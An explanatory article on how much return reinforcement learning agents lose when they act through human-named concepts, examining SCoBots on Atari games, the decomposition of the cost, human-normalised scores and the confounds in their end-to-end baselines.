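# Performance cost of concept bottleneck policies for reinforcement learning agents

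## What is a concept bottleneck policy, and what counts as its cost?

A concept bottleneck policy is a rule that chooses an agent's actions using only quantities that people have named, such as the position of a ball or the distance between two players. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most such agents use a neural network that turns raw input, usually the pixels of a screen, directly into actions, and it is hard to tell what information the network has extracted from them. With a concept bottleneck, a person can see which values led to an action and correct any that are wrong. But information that the concepts leave out can't influence the action, so the agent may also perform worse. Only a few research groups have measured how much worse, mostly on old Atari video games and simple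 control tasks.

### States, actions and rewards in Pong

Pong, an Atari game with two paddles and a ball, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Farama, a foundation that maintains reinforcement learning software, distributes a version for research. The agent moves the right paddle and the computer the left, according to Farama's *Pong* page. The screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and there are six joystick commands, which in effect move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is.

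At each time step, the game is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the game produces a reward and a new state. In Pong, the reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, −1 when it gets past the agent's, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode. An episode of Pong lasts until one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

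Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. Published Atari scores are normally undiscounted totals.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) put Atari games into this form and trained a network to play seven of them from the pixels, the rewards and the list of legal actions, with no hand-designed visual features. An agent like this, with no required intermediate concepts, is called an end-to-end agent, and it is the usual baseline for a bottleneck agent. Most of the relevant studies train both kinds of agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and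 colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several passes of updates over that data. It clips the objective so that moving an action's probability far from its old value brings no further gain.

### From image classifiers to policies

The concept bottleneck comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea and split a classifier into two functions, y = f(g(x)). The function g predicts a list of concepts from an image x, and f predicts the label y from that list alone. In one application, x is a knee x-ray, the list holds ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is the severity of arthritis. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, the list holds 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of 200 species. Because f uses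 only the list, a radiologist who recognises that a predicted bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and have f recompute the severity.

Koh and colleagues trained the two functions sequentially in some models, fitting g to the concept labels and then f to the predictions of the trained g. In others, they trained the functions jointly, minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A smaller λ gives the concepts less weight, and as λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

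Their results show that a bottleneck can increase error, leave it unchanged, or reduce it. On the x-rays, the bottleneck helped: both the sequential and the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on the four-level severity scale, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5% of species wrong, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%. Joint training closed most of the gap because it lets g adjust its concept values in whatever direction helps f. The concept predictions did not get worse (3.1% of attributes wrong, against 3.4% for the sequential model), so it is hard to know what else the values had come to encode. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that when such a model learns end to end, its graded concept values can encode information about the target beyond whether each concept is present.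 A jointly trained bottleneck may therefore appear to lose little performance partly because its concept values leak this extra information.

To get a policy, one replaces the image with a state s and the label with an action. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the result as

π(s) = f(g(s)),

where g is the concept predictor and f the action selector. The joint loss carries over too:

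L = L_RL + λL_C.

L_RL is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, and falls as the policy shifts towards actions that led to more reward than expected. L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones. It is typically a squared error for continuous quantities, such as position, and a classification loss for categories. Computing L_C requires true concept values for the states in the training data. A simulator can often supply these automatically, but a human annotator cannot label millions of frames.

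Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of loss, without a separate weight λ, for teams of robots playing tag. A policy that chooses actions from the concepts alone works only if they contain all the information it needs, which the paper calls "a strict assumption in practice". They also tested a policy with a bypass, which lets information outside the named concepts influence the action.

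### Why a policy needs relations and motion

Bone spurs and wing colours are properties of a single object in a still image. Such properties alone are of little use in Pong, where the ball's colour and size are irrelevant and even its height means little until compared with the paddle's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) introduce SCoBots, Atari agents that act through named objects and the relations between them. They present the use of relations as the main difference from earlier bottleneck models. Agents without bottlenecks can need relations too. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already extended a set of simple hand-made screen features to capture the spatial relationships between pairs of objects.

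A concept bottleneck also needs information about motion, such as the ball's velocity in Pong or its position one frame earlier. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) points out that one frame of Pong shows where the paddles and the ball are but not where the ball is heading, and the best place for the paddle depends on that. Mnih and colleagues had dealt with this by stacking the last four frames into a single input.

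Relations and motion affect the performance cost in different ways. If the concepts include only current positions, adding the ball's velocity gives the action selector information it could not have recovered from those positions. Adding the vertical distance between paddle and ball provides no new information when both heights are already included, since it is just their difference, but it makes choosing an action easier. A neural network can learn to subtract, but an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed threshold, so without the distance it needs many branches to approximate the test of whether the ball is above the paddle.

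### The cost and its three parts

Write J for the average return of an agent over its test episodes. The cost of a bottleneck is then

cost = J(end-to-end agent) − J(concept bottleneck policy).

When a study reports win rates, the same subtraction applies. A positive cost means that the bottleneck reduced return. The cost is sometimes negative, meaning that the agent did better with the bottleneck. In Boxing, for example, SCoBots without expert guidance averaged 97.1 points over three training runs, while the end-to-end PPO agents of Delfosse and colleagues averaged 90.3, a cost of −6.8.

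The measured performance loss depends as much on the end-to-end agent as on the bottleneck, so both agents should have the same game version, a comparable training budget and the same test conditions. *Prism* (2026) finds no measurable loss from adding a concept bottleneck to game-playing agents. For one type of agent, the bottleneck version even performed better, but the test conditions differed. The version without a bottleneck still took occasional random actions, while the bottleneck version always took the action it rated highest. *Prism* attributes the apparent advantage to this difference.

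A single figure also hides where the return went. Between an end-to-end agent and a fully readable bottleneck policy lie two intermediate agents: a neural action selector that receives the true concept values, and the same kind of selector working from predicted values. Subtracting neighbours gives

cost = (J(end-to-end) − J(true concepts)) + (J(true concepts) − J(predicted concepts)) + (J(predicted concepts) − J(readable selector)).

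The *concept-set difference*, J(end-to-end) − J(true concepts), measures the effect of replacing the pixels with a list of correct named values. The *prediction difference*, J(true concepts) − J(predicted concepts), comes from errors in the concept predictor. Such errors can do more damage in a game than in a classifier, because misjudging the ball's position leads to a wrong move, which affects every state that follows. The *readability difference*, J(predicted concepts) − J(readable selector), comes from replacing the neural selector with a decision tree or similar model so that a person can follow the decision rule as well as its inputs. The usual method is distillation, which means training the simple model to imitate the neural one.

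The three parts add up to the total by construction, but only if all four agents are measured on the same task, and the size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. Each of the main studies covers only some of the parts. Delfosse and colleagues read object positions almost without error from the console's memory, so their main scores include almost no prediction difference. Ye and colleagues measure this difference by comparing their agents with a PPO agent trained on the true concept values, which scores 21 points in Pong and about 86 in Boxing. They use that agent's score as the maximum, rather than an end-to-end agent's, so when they report that a policy reaches nearly 100% of the maximum, the percentage doesn't measure the concept-set difference.

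The concept-set difference is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because it combines two effects that can offset each other. The first is missing information. A concept-based policy treats all states with the same concept values alike, so it loses return wherever two such states require different actions (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*). The second is easier learning. The network of Mnih and colleagues receives 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, more than 28,000 per decision, and must learn to locate the ball from them. An agent that starts from a short list of positions and velocities does not have to learn this.

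A little algebra separates the two. Let B be the best return that any policy could reach from the full state, and B_c the best that any policy could reach from the concepts alone. Then

J(end-to-end) − J(true concepts) = (B − B_c) + (B_c − J(true concepts)) − (B − J(end-to-end)).

The term B − B_c is the performance lost because the concepts leave out information. It can't be negative, because the concepts can be computed from the full state. The other two terms are learning shortfalls, the gaps between what each agent achieved and the best it could have achieved with its input. If the end-to-end agent falls far short of B after a limited training run, the whole difference can be near zero or negative even when the concepts leave out useful information.

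The tag experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues show how large the learning effect can be. With two robots on each side in simulation, the policy with a full set of concepts and no bypass won 83% of its games, and the policy without concepts won 19%. Both networks received the same positions, velocities and orientations as input, so the advantage cannot have come from having more information during play. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute it to the concept loss, which steered the network towards useful features and stabilised training. The policy without concepts is therefore a weak baseline. It learned badly, so its 19% win rate is little evidence of what a well-trained end-to-end agent could do in the same game.

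### Putting games on one scale

Returns from different games are not comparable, since one point means a won rally in Pong and very little in a game whose scores run to the thousands. Atari studies therefore often report a human-normalised score:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

The human-normalised score sets random play at 0 and a reference human player at 100. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues list −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for the human and 17.5 for SCoBots whose concepts an expert had pruned. The SCoBots' normalised score is 100 × (17.5 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or about 108. Their end-to-end agent scored 16.4 points, which normalises to about 105, so the cost on this scale is roughly −3. Some papers, including *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), leave out the factor of 100.

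The scale depends on which human score is used as the reference. Delfosse and colleagues use a human score of 4.3 for Boxing, whereas *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 12.1, with the same random score of 0.1. The cost of −6.8 points in Boxing becomes about −162 with the lower reference and about −57 with the higher one. Neither figure gives more information about the agents than the raw difference does, and an average over several games can depend mostly on a game like Boxing, where the human reference is barely above random play.

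## How does an Atari agent act through named objects and relations?

SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, reach each decision through two lists of named values. Delfosse and colleagues divide the policy into three functions:

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))).

The object extractor ω turns the latest frames, s, into a list of objects and their properties. The relation extractor μ turns that list into relational concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and the action selector ρ turns those concepts into a joystick command. In the general form f(g(s)), ω and μ make up the concept predictor g, and ρ is f. If the paddle moves the wrong way, a person can check the ball's recorded position first, then the distances computed from it, and then the rule that used those distances.

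### From frames to objects

The first list gives each object's class (such as "ball" or "enemy"), x and y position, position at the previous step, height and width, orientation if the game has one, and most common colour as red, green and blue values. The previous position lets the next stage compute motion.

The example below is a single moment in Pong. Its coordinates are invented, but they fit the real court, where vertical positions run from 34 to 190 and a paddle is 16 pixels tall. The y coordinate starts at the top of the screen and increases downwards.

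| Object | Position (x, y) | Previous position | Width × height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's paddle ("player") | (140, 112) | (140, 112) | 4 × 16 |
| Ball | (96, 38) | (92, 42) | 2 × 4 |
| Opponent's paddle ("enemy") | (16, 44) | (16, 48) | 4 × 16 |

The ball is near the top of the court, rising and moving right towards the agent's paddle, which is stationary at mid-height. A full list of objects would also include the two score displays.

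### From objects to relations

The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. None of them has anything to learn.

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance along an axis | Signed horizontal or vertical gap between two objects |
| Euclidean distance | Straight-line distance between two objects |
| Speed | Number of pixels an object moved in the last step |
| Velocity | The same movement, split into horizontal and vertical parts |
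| Trajectory | Projection of one object onto the straight path of another |
| Centre | Midpoint of the shortest line between two objects |
| Colour | Name of the colour category, such as red |

In the published rules, the signed distance D(a, b) appears to be b's coordinate minus a's. On that reading, the vertical distance D(ball, player) in the example is 112 − 38 = 74 pixels, so the paddle is well below the ball. The vertical distance D(enemy, player) is 112 − 44 = 68 pixels. The ball's velocity is (4, −4), and its speed is about 5.7 pixels per step. The extractor can also copy a plain property into the second list unchanged, so the final list includes some concepts that describe a single object, such as the paddle's vertical position on the screen.

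People choose the functions. Delfosse and colleagues start with general ones that suit many games, and a user can add or remove some. Their conference poster suggests that a large language model given a description of the game could also supply relations. For their guided agents, the researchers acted as the expert and cut the list separately for each game. They kept trajectory only in Tennis and the centre function only in Skiing, and they dropped colour in every game. Colour would matter in MsPacman, where it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones, but that game was not among the nine they tested. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they removed every relation, even though relations are the design's main novelty, so the guided agent there acts on the properties of single objects.

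A neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of objects on an Atari screen varies. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes how SCoBots deal with this. A person sets the number of objects for each class in advance, which creates numbered slots such as Monkey1 and Monkey2. At every step, the program fills each class's slots with detected objects in order of their distance from the player. It discards any objects left over and assigns zero to every relational concept that depends on an empty slot.

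The values still have names, but a person reading them has to know these bookkeeping conventions. A distance of zero can mean that two objects are level with each other or that one of them is missing. Monkey1 is whichever monkey is nearest, so when a second monkey gets closer than the first, the values in both slots jump even though nothing on the screen has jumped.

The list also grows quickly with the number of objects. Each two-object function produces at least one number for every ordered pair of different objects, and n objects form n(n − 1) such pairs. Pong's three moving objects form six, since the full set includes both D(ball, player) and D(player, ball). For trajectory, an object can also pair with itself, which makes nine combinations.

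### From relations to an action

Delfosse and colleagues first use PPO to train the action selector as a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They then distil it into a decision tree, so the final rule is a chain of comparisons.

They print one such chain from an unguided Pong agent, which moves its paddle up when six conditions all hold. Four of them test the vertical distance D(ball, player), and the strictest requires it to be more than 72 pixels. The fifth requires the paddle's y coordinate to be at most 116, and the sixth requires the vertical distance D(enemy, player) to be more than 8.

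The example frame satisfies them all, with values of 74, 112 and 68. The agents play through the Gymnasium software. In Pong, its RIGHT command raises the paddle, and its basic command list has no UP.

Moving up is a good choice here because the ball will bounce off the top of the court on the next step and reach the paddle's column at about y = 74, above the paddle's current position. None of the functions expresses this reason. A straight-line projection would put the ball off the screen, at y = −6, when it reaches that column after 11 steps. The selector can learn about bounces from the ball's position and velocity, but its rules will never include a concept called "bounce".

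The final condition is more surprising because it depends on the opponent's position. If the opponent's paddle were at y = 108 and everything else stayed the same, D(enemy, player) would fall to 4 and the decision would leave this branch, even though the ball's position and motion would be unchanged. Delfosse and colleagues took this dependence as a sign of a shortcut.

### What separate training rules out

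Of the three stages, only the action selector learns from the game's reward. The object extractor is finished before reinforcement learning begins, and people write the relation extractor by hand. Delfosse and colleagues argue that this simplifies the optimisation problem.

Computing relations with fixed functions also prevents the leakage of extra information that can occur in jointly trained bottlenecks. In a SCoBot, the vertical distance between ball and paddle is the result of a subtraction, and training can't make it encode anything else. But training on the reward can't improve the concepts either. If a SCoBot's list of concepts lacks something the game requires, a person has to notice and add it.

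### Objects read from memory

The SCoBots that Delfosse and colleagues evaluated get their object lists from OCAtari, a software library that covers more than 50 Atari games and reads object attributes directly from the console's memory instead of the screen. According to its documentation, OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* gives each object a category, a position, a width and height, the previous position, the movement since then and, in some games, an orientation. It also marks objects that are only part of the on-screen display, such as a score.

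OCAtari's second method finds objects in the picture from their colours and positions. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues describe it in *OCAtari* as slow but accurate and use it as a benchmark for the memory method. Both methods require people to work out, for each game, what the objects are and how to find them.

A SCoBot therefore doesn't have to locate the ball, work out which of two similar shapes it controls, or match objects between frames. Grandien and colleagues note that OCAtari had done this matching implicitly, so they had to add a tracking algorithm when they built the first SCoBots that work from the screen. Their simple tracker can fail when objects cross or overlap. SCoBots also receive colour values, which is an advantage in principle because the end-to-end agents of Delfosse and colleagues saw only black-and-white frames.

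The end-to-end agents had the advantage of receiving four frames, while a SCoBot's object list has only the current and previous positions. Two positions are enough to calculate velocity but not acceleration. This hardly matters for Pong's ball, which flies straight between bounces, but it could matter for an object that speeds up or follows a curve.

OCAtari can also return a number for some displays, such as a clock or an oxygen gauge. Delfosse and colleagues leave this number out of the properties their SCoBots use, so a SCoBot would have to infer the oxygen level from something else, such as the width of the bar.

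### Training time

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million frames and reported how long that took. The guided agents use the researchers' shortened lists of concepts, and the unguided agents use the full set.

| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | End-to-end agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 7:08 | 12:12 | 8:07 |
| Bowling | 7:17 | 8:20 | 11:13 |
| Boxing | 7:26 | 7:32 | 11:20 |
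| Freeway | 7:34 | 9:44 | 11:13 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 21:21 | 10:43 |
| Pong | 5:42 | 7:41 | 10:55 |
| Seaquest | 8:53 | 25:12 | 10:51 |
| Skiing | 7:02 | 8:38 | 10:37 |
| Tennis | 11:19 | 11:25 | 12:08 |
| **Mean** | **7:35** | **12:27** | **10:47** |

The unguided agents were slower than the end-to-end agents on average but faster in six of the nine games. Most of their high average comes from Kangaroo and Seaquest, which have many objects, and the program computed the concept values one after another on a single processor. The OCAtari poster lists 18 objects for one frame of Kangaroo, including lives, score and timer. A two-object function applied to all of them would have to handle 306 ordered pairs at every step, compared with six for Pong's moving objects. Delfosse and colleagues expect that running these computations on a graphics card would save considerable time.

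These figures measure how fast the computer gets through a fixed number of frames, not how many frames an agent needs to play well. They also depend on the fast memory reads. A SCoBot that had to find its objects in the picture would take longer.

### Mazes and platforms

An object list describes things that have a position and a size, but it is much less suited to describing the space between them. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of MsPacman, where the player has to find a way through a maze. A ghost 20 pixels away may be an immediate threat, or it may be behind a wall and a long detour away, and the distance functions return the same value in both cases. None of the functions computes whether a wall lies between two objects or how long the shortest open route is. Delfosse and colleagues leave such concepts to future work and suggest that other representations could bring in path-finding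 methods such as A*, which finds shortest routes.

Platform games have a similar problem, even when the platforms are on the list. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey on the top floor. In the frame on the OCAtari poster, the player is at (65, 141), the joey is at (121, 12), and the ladders on the way up are at x = 132, 20 and 132. The joey is only 56 pixels to the right, but to reach it the kangaroo must go 67 pixels right to the first ladder, 112 left to the second, 112 right to the third and then 11 left, which is 302 pixels horizontally in total. All these coordinates are available, but no function combines them into "next ladder" or "length of the route". Delfosse and colleagues instead gave their guided agent an extra reward for moving right or left depending on the floor.

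A SCoBot may still be able to play such games, because the selector can learn a separate rule for each floor, or for each corridor of a maze, from the player's coordinates alone, as long as the layout stays the same. But it has to memorise the map through many comparisons with fixed thresholds, and those rules would be useless in a new layout. MsPacman's dots add another difficulty, since the agent needs to know which ones it has already eaten, and a list with a slot for every dot would be very long.

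Most of the nine games that Delfosse and colleagues tested involve lining up with, hitting or avoiding a moving object, which distances and velocities describe well. Only Kangaroo depends on climbing between platforms, and none of the games requires finding a way through a maze like MsPacman's.

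## How do concept-based Atari agents score against end-to-end agents?

SCoBots match or beat the end-to-end agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the same number of frames, but stronger end-to-end agents score much higher than SCoBots in several games. Delfosse and colleagues call the performance of SCoBots "competitive" in their abstract, but how well that description fits depends on the baseline, because their main end-to-end agent scored very low in some games. In Kangaroo, it averaged 790 points, while an agent using the same algorithm in an older version of the game software averaged 13,297.

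### Nine games at 20 million frames

Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent with three random seeds per game, for 20 million frames. They tested the agent every 500,000 frames and kept the best version from each run, which then played 20 new episodes. Each score below is therefore an average over 60 episodes, but from only three training runs.

Keeping the best version of each agent raises the scores a little, because it ignores any decline late in training. This benefits both concept-based and end-to-end agents, but choosing the best of about 40 versions helps an agent more if its results vary widely.

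| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | PPO-v5 | PPO-v4 | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 ± 730 | 5,080 ± 615 | 2,127 ± 149 | 10,433 ± 2,773 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137.4 ± 24.1 | 106.6 ± 41.8 | 102.2 ± 39.1 | 51.4 ± 18.0 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 69.0 ± 10.9 | 97.1 ± 2.2 | 90.3 ± 3.0 | 99.5 ± 1.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 33.6 ± 0.2 | 33.6 ± 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
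| Kangaroo | 4,050 ± 218 | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 790 ± 281 | 13,297 ± 1,111 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 ± 1.8 | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 16.4 ± 1.5 | 20.9 ± 0.2 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 ± 377 | 1,055 ± 273 | 837 ± 47 | 1,262 ± 446 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 ± 3,326 | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −22,983 ± 10,333 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | −0.9 ± 0.1 | −1.2 ± 0.3 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

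PPO-v5 and PPO-v4 are end-to-end agents trained in different versions of the game software. The SCoBots played only in v5, so PPO-v5 is the matched baseline.

Both PPO columns come from neural networks, but the paper does not make clear whether the SCoBots columns do. In the caption to its main chart, "SCoBots" means guided decision trees, and the agents without guidance appear to be neural networks. If the table follows the same convention, the guided column comes from trees and the unguided column from networks. But the table has no such labels, and the testing procedure described with it picks the best version saved during training. That fits networks better than trees, since Delfosse and colleagues make the trees only after training. The difference between the two SCoBots columns may therefore reflect distillation as well as guidance.

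The unguided column is the fairer test of the bottleneck itself, because the guided agents had help that no end-to-end agent received. They got extra rewards during training in Skiing and Kangaroo, and shorter lists of joystick commands in some games. In Kangaroo, for example, they chose among 8 commands instead of 18.

### Does parity hold in every game?

According to Delfosse and colleagues, SCoBots perform at least as well as end-to-end agents in all nine games and slightly better in five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). The unguided column fits this description well. The average there is higher than PPO-v5's in seven games, equal in Skiing, and 0.8 of a point lower in Freeway. In Asterix, Boxing and Kangaroo, the lead is larger than the spread between runs. In Bowling, Pong, Seaquest and Tennis, the ranges overlap, and three runs are too few to tell which agent is better.

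In Boxing, guided SCoBots scored 69.0, which is 21.3 points below PPO-v5's 90.3, and the ranges are far apart. The expert's choice of concepts may explain the gap. For Boxing, the researchers removed each fighter's previous position and the speed and velocity functions, so the guided agent had no direct information about motion. The unguided agent had all three and scored 97.1. If the guided score comes from a decision tree, distillation could also account for part of the gap.

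Two of the ties are little evidence of skill. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBots and PPO-v5 have the same average and spread to the last printed digit, and PPO-v4 is only 21 points away. All three did worse than random play. The agents could have learned the same few useless behaviours, or someone could have copied a number into the wrong column. Either way, the two agents are level only because neither learned to ski. In Seaquest, all the agents scored far below the human reference.

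The guided result in Tennis is also odd. The agents scored exactly 0.0 with no spread, which suggests that they had found a way to prevent points from being scored, for instance by never serving. Their score is higher than PPO-v5's −0.9 and the human reference of −8.3, but they may have achieved it without playing much tennis.

Human-normalised scores make the size of these differences easier to compare. The next table uses the random and human scores listed above.

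| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | PPO-v5 | PPO-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 58 | 59 | 23 | 123 |
| Bowling | 83 | 61 | 57 | 21 |
| Boxing | 1,640 | 2,310 | 2,148 | 2,367 |
| Freeway | 111 | 111 | 114 | 114 |
| Kangaroo | 134 | 91 | 25 | 444 |
| Pong | 108 | 107 | 105 | 118 |
| Seaquest | 12 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Skiing | 83 | −46 | −46 | −46 |
| Tennis | 154 | 169 | 148 | 146 |
| **Median** | **108** | **91** | **57** | **118** |

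The median is more useful here than the mean, which Boxing would dominate. Even the unguided SCoBots have a median score well above PPO-v5's (91 against 57), though below PPO-v4's (118). This ordering is clearest in Asterix and Kangaroo. In Asterix, the unguided SCoBots score about two and a half times as many points as PPO-v5, but PPO-v4 scores twice as many as the SCoBots. In Kangaroo, the SCoBots score about three and a half times as many as PPO-v5, but PPO-v4 scores almost five times as many as the SCoBots.

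### Why PPO scores 790 in one version and 13,297 in the other

Delfosse and colleagues write that using v5 leaves their end-to-end agents "slightly worse" than the PPO agents in the original publication. The gap is more than slight in Kangaroo, where the original agents scored 9,929. Their PPO-v4 agents beat the original scores in all nine games except Skiing, so their implementation works. The difference must come from the settings, at least three of which changed together.

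| Setting | PPO-v4 | PPO-v5 and SCoBots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the game repeats the previous action | 0% | 25% |
| Frames per chosen action | 4 | 5, according to Delfosse and colleagues |
| Rewards during training | Clipped | Not clipped |

In v5, according to Gymnasium, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previously executed action instead of taking the one the agent has just chosen. In Pong, for example, the paddle may start or stop late. The *Changelog* for SLM Lab, a reinforcement learning library, describes these repeats as simulating the console's randomness and notes that they make evaluation harder. They also make it a better test, because without them the same actions from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence. Delfosse and colleagues chose v5 to prevent this kind of overfitting.

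Atari agents usually choose an action once, and the software repeats it for several frames, which is called frame skipping. If each action lasts four frames, 20 million frames contain 5 million decisions. With five frames, they contain 4 million, and the agent controls the game more coarsely. It is uncertain whether this setting differed. Delfosse and colleagues give five frames for v5, but the version 0.7 release notes for the underlying software, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, list a skip of four frames alongside the 25% repeat probability.

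Reward clipping replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, while the reported score still uses the real points. Clipping keeps rewards on the same scale in every game, so one set of training parameters can work for all of them, but the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

Pong and Freeway help to separate these effects because their rewards are already +1, 0 or −1, so clipping doesn't change them. In Freeway, PPO scored 33.6 in both versions. In Pong, its score fell from 20.9 to 16.4, a drop of about 13 points on the human-normalised scale. Repeated actions and frame skipping therefore seem to have a modest effect in these two games. The loss of clipping is a plausible cause of the collapses in Asterix and Kangaroo, which award tens or hundreds of points at a time.

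The way PPO trains agents could explain such a collapse. Besides the policy, PPO trains an estimate of future return, using a squared error as the loss. When rewards are a hundred times larger, that loss can be ten thousand times larger. Delfosse and colleagues normalised the part of the loss that trains the policy, so that part does not grow with the rewards. Their end-to-end agents followed the software's default design, in which the policy and the return estimate share one set of image-processing layers, so the loss for the return estimate can dominate the training of those layers. The SCoBots used small separate networks for the two tasks, which would protect them from this problem. If this explanation is right, training without reward clipping put the end-to-end agents at a disadvantage unrelated to concepts.

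Bowling fits the same account: PPO scored 102.2 points without clipping and 51.4 with it. After clipping, a throw earns +1 whether it knocks down one pin or nine, so the agent has little incentive to knock down more pins.

These comparisons are suggestive, but they can't establish the cause because no agent in the table combines v5 with clipped rewards. Tuning may also have contributed. The end-to-end agents used the standard PPO settings for Atari, which researchers had developed with clipped rewards, while the SCoBots started from a learning rate four times as high. According to the main text, the end-to-end agents received a stack of four frames, but according to the appendix, frame stacking "is not used". An end-to-end agent limited to single frames would have been at a clear disadvantage.

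Neither baseline cleanly measures how much the bottleneck lowers scores. PPO-v5 used the same game version and unclipped rewards as the SCoBots, but those rewards may have hurt its scores. PPO-v4 used settings that suit the algorithm, but it played an easier version of the games. SCoBots might also score higher in v4, but the table doesn't include that test.

### After 200 million frames

A larger set of tests from 2025 helps, because it includes end-to-end agents that trained for longer and faced the 25% chance of repeated actions. Researchers tested twelve kinds of agent on 17 Atari games, seven of which are also in the SCoBots comparison. Six of the twelve saw only pixels. The PPO agents among these trained for 200 million frames, ten times the SCoBots budget, and used a different image-processing network. The other five were

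- DQN, the agent that Mnih and colleagues introduced, which learns how much return to expect from each action,
- C51, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their average,
- M-DQN, which adds a term that discourages the agent from committing too firmly to one action,
- i-DQN, a 2025 method that learns several successive improvements of its estimates at once, and
- IMPALA, which trains from many copies of the game in parallel.

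Two of the other agents, a SCoBot and an agent here called object-list PPO, used lists of objects. Object-list PPO received the positions, outlines and classes of the objects in two successive frames, but no relations between them. It is therefore also a concept bottleneck policy. The table shows their scores on the unmodified games.

| Game | PPO from pixels | Best of six pixel agents | Object-list PPO | SCoBots |
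|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,052 | 1,481 (M-DQN) | 357 | 116 |
| Asterix | 8,588 | 10,212 (DQN) | 733 | 883 |
| BankHeist | 1,062 | 1,319 (M-DQN) | 1,163 | 720 |
| Bowling | 67 | 67 (PPO) | 99 | 51 |
| Boxing | 99 | 99 (PPO) | 87 | 51 |
| Breakout | 391 | 391 (PPO) | 38 | 21 |
| FishingDerby | 41 | 42 (M-DQN) | 18 | 23 |
| Freeway | 31 | 34 (M-DQN) | 31 | 30 |
| Frostbite | 301 | 8,349 (M-DQN) | 2,821 | 1,931 |
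| Jamesbond | 2,216 | 11,778 (IMPALA) | 591 | 175 |
| Kangaroo | 13,525 | 14,269 (i-DQN) | 0 | 0 |
| MsPacman | 7,225 | 7,225 (PPO) | 4,583 | 3,620 |
| Pong | 18 | 20 (M-DQN) | 19 | 16 |
| Riverraid | 16,186 | 17,421 (IMPALA) | 2,175 | 2,230 |
| Seaquest | 1,836 | 123,623 (C51) | 293 | 293 |
| SpaceInvaders | 1,406 | 11,514 (IMPALA) | 278 | 335 |
| StarGunner | 29,288 | 166,881 (IMPALA) | 10,166 | 11,550 |

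Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, so a few very good or very bad episodes don't dominate it. The researchers ran 30 episodes per game, each starting with a random number of idle steps.

In Kangaroo, PPO from pixels scored 13,525, about the same as PPO-v4's 13,297, even though the game now repeated a quarter of the actions. The repeats therefore can't explain why PPO-v5 scored only 790. In Asterix, PPO reached 8,588 under the same conditions, four times the score of PPO-v5. More training, a different network or better settings could each explain the improvement, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Even with repeated actions, the matched baseline of Delfosse and colleagues was clearly far below what end-to-end PPO can score in these two games.

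SCoBots scored below PPO from pixels in 16 of the 17 games, although the differences in Freeway and Pong are within the uncertainty. The exception is Frostbite, where PPO is a weak baseline. PPO scored 301 in that game, while DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN all scored more than 5,000.

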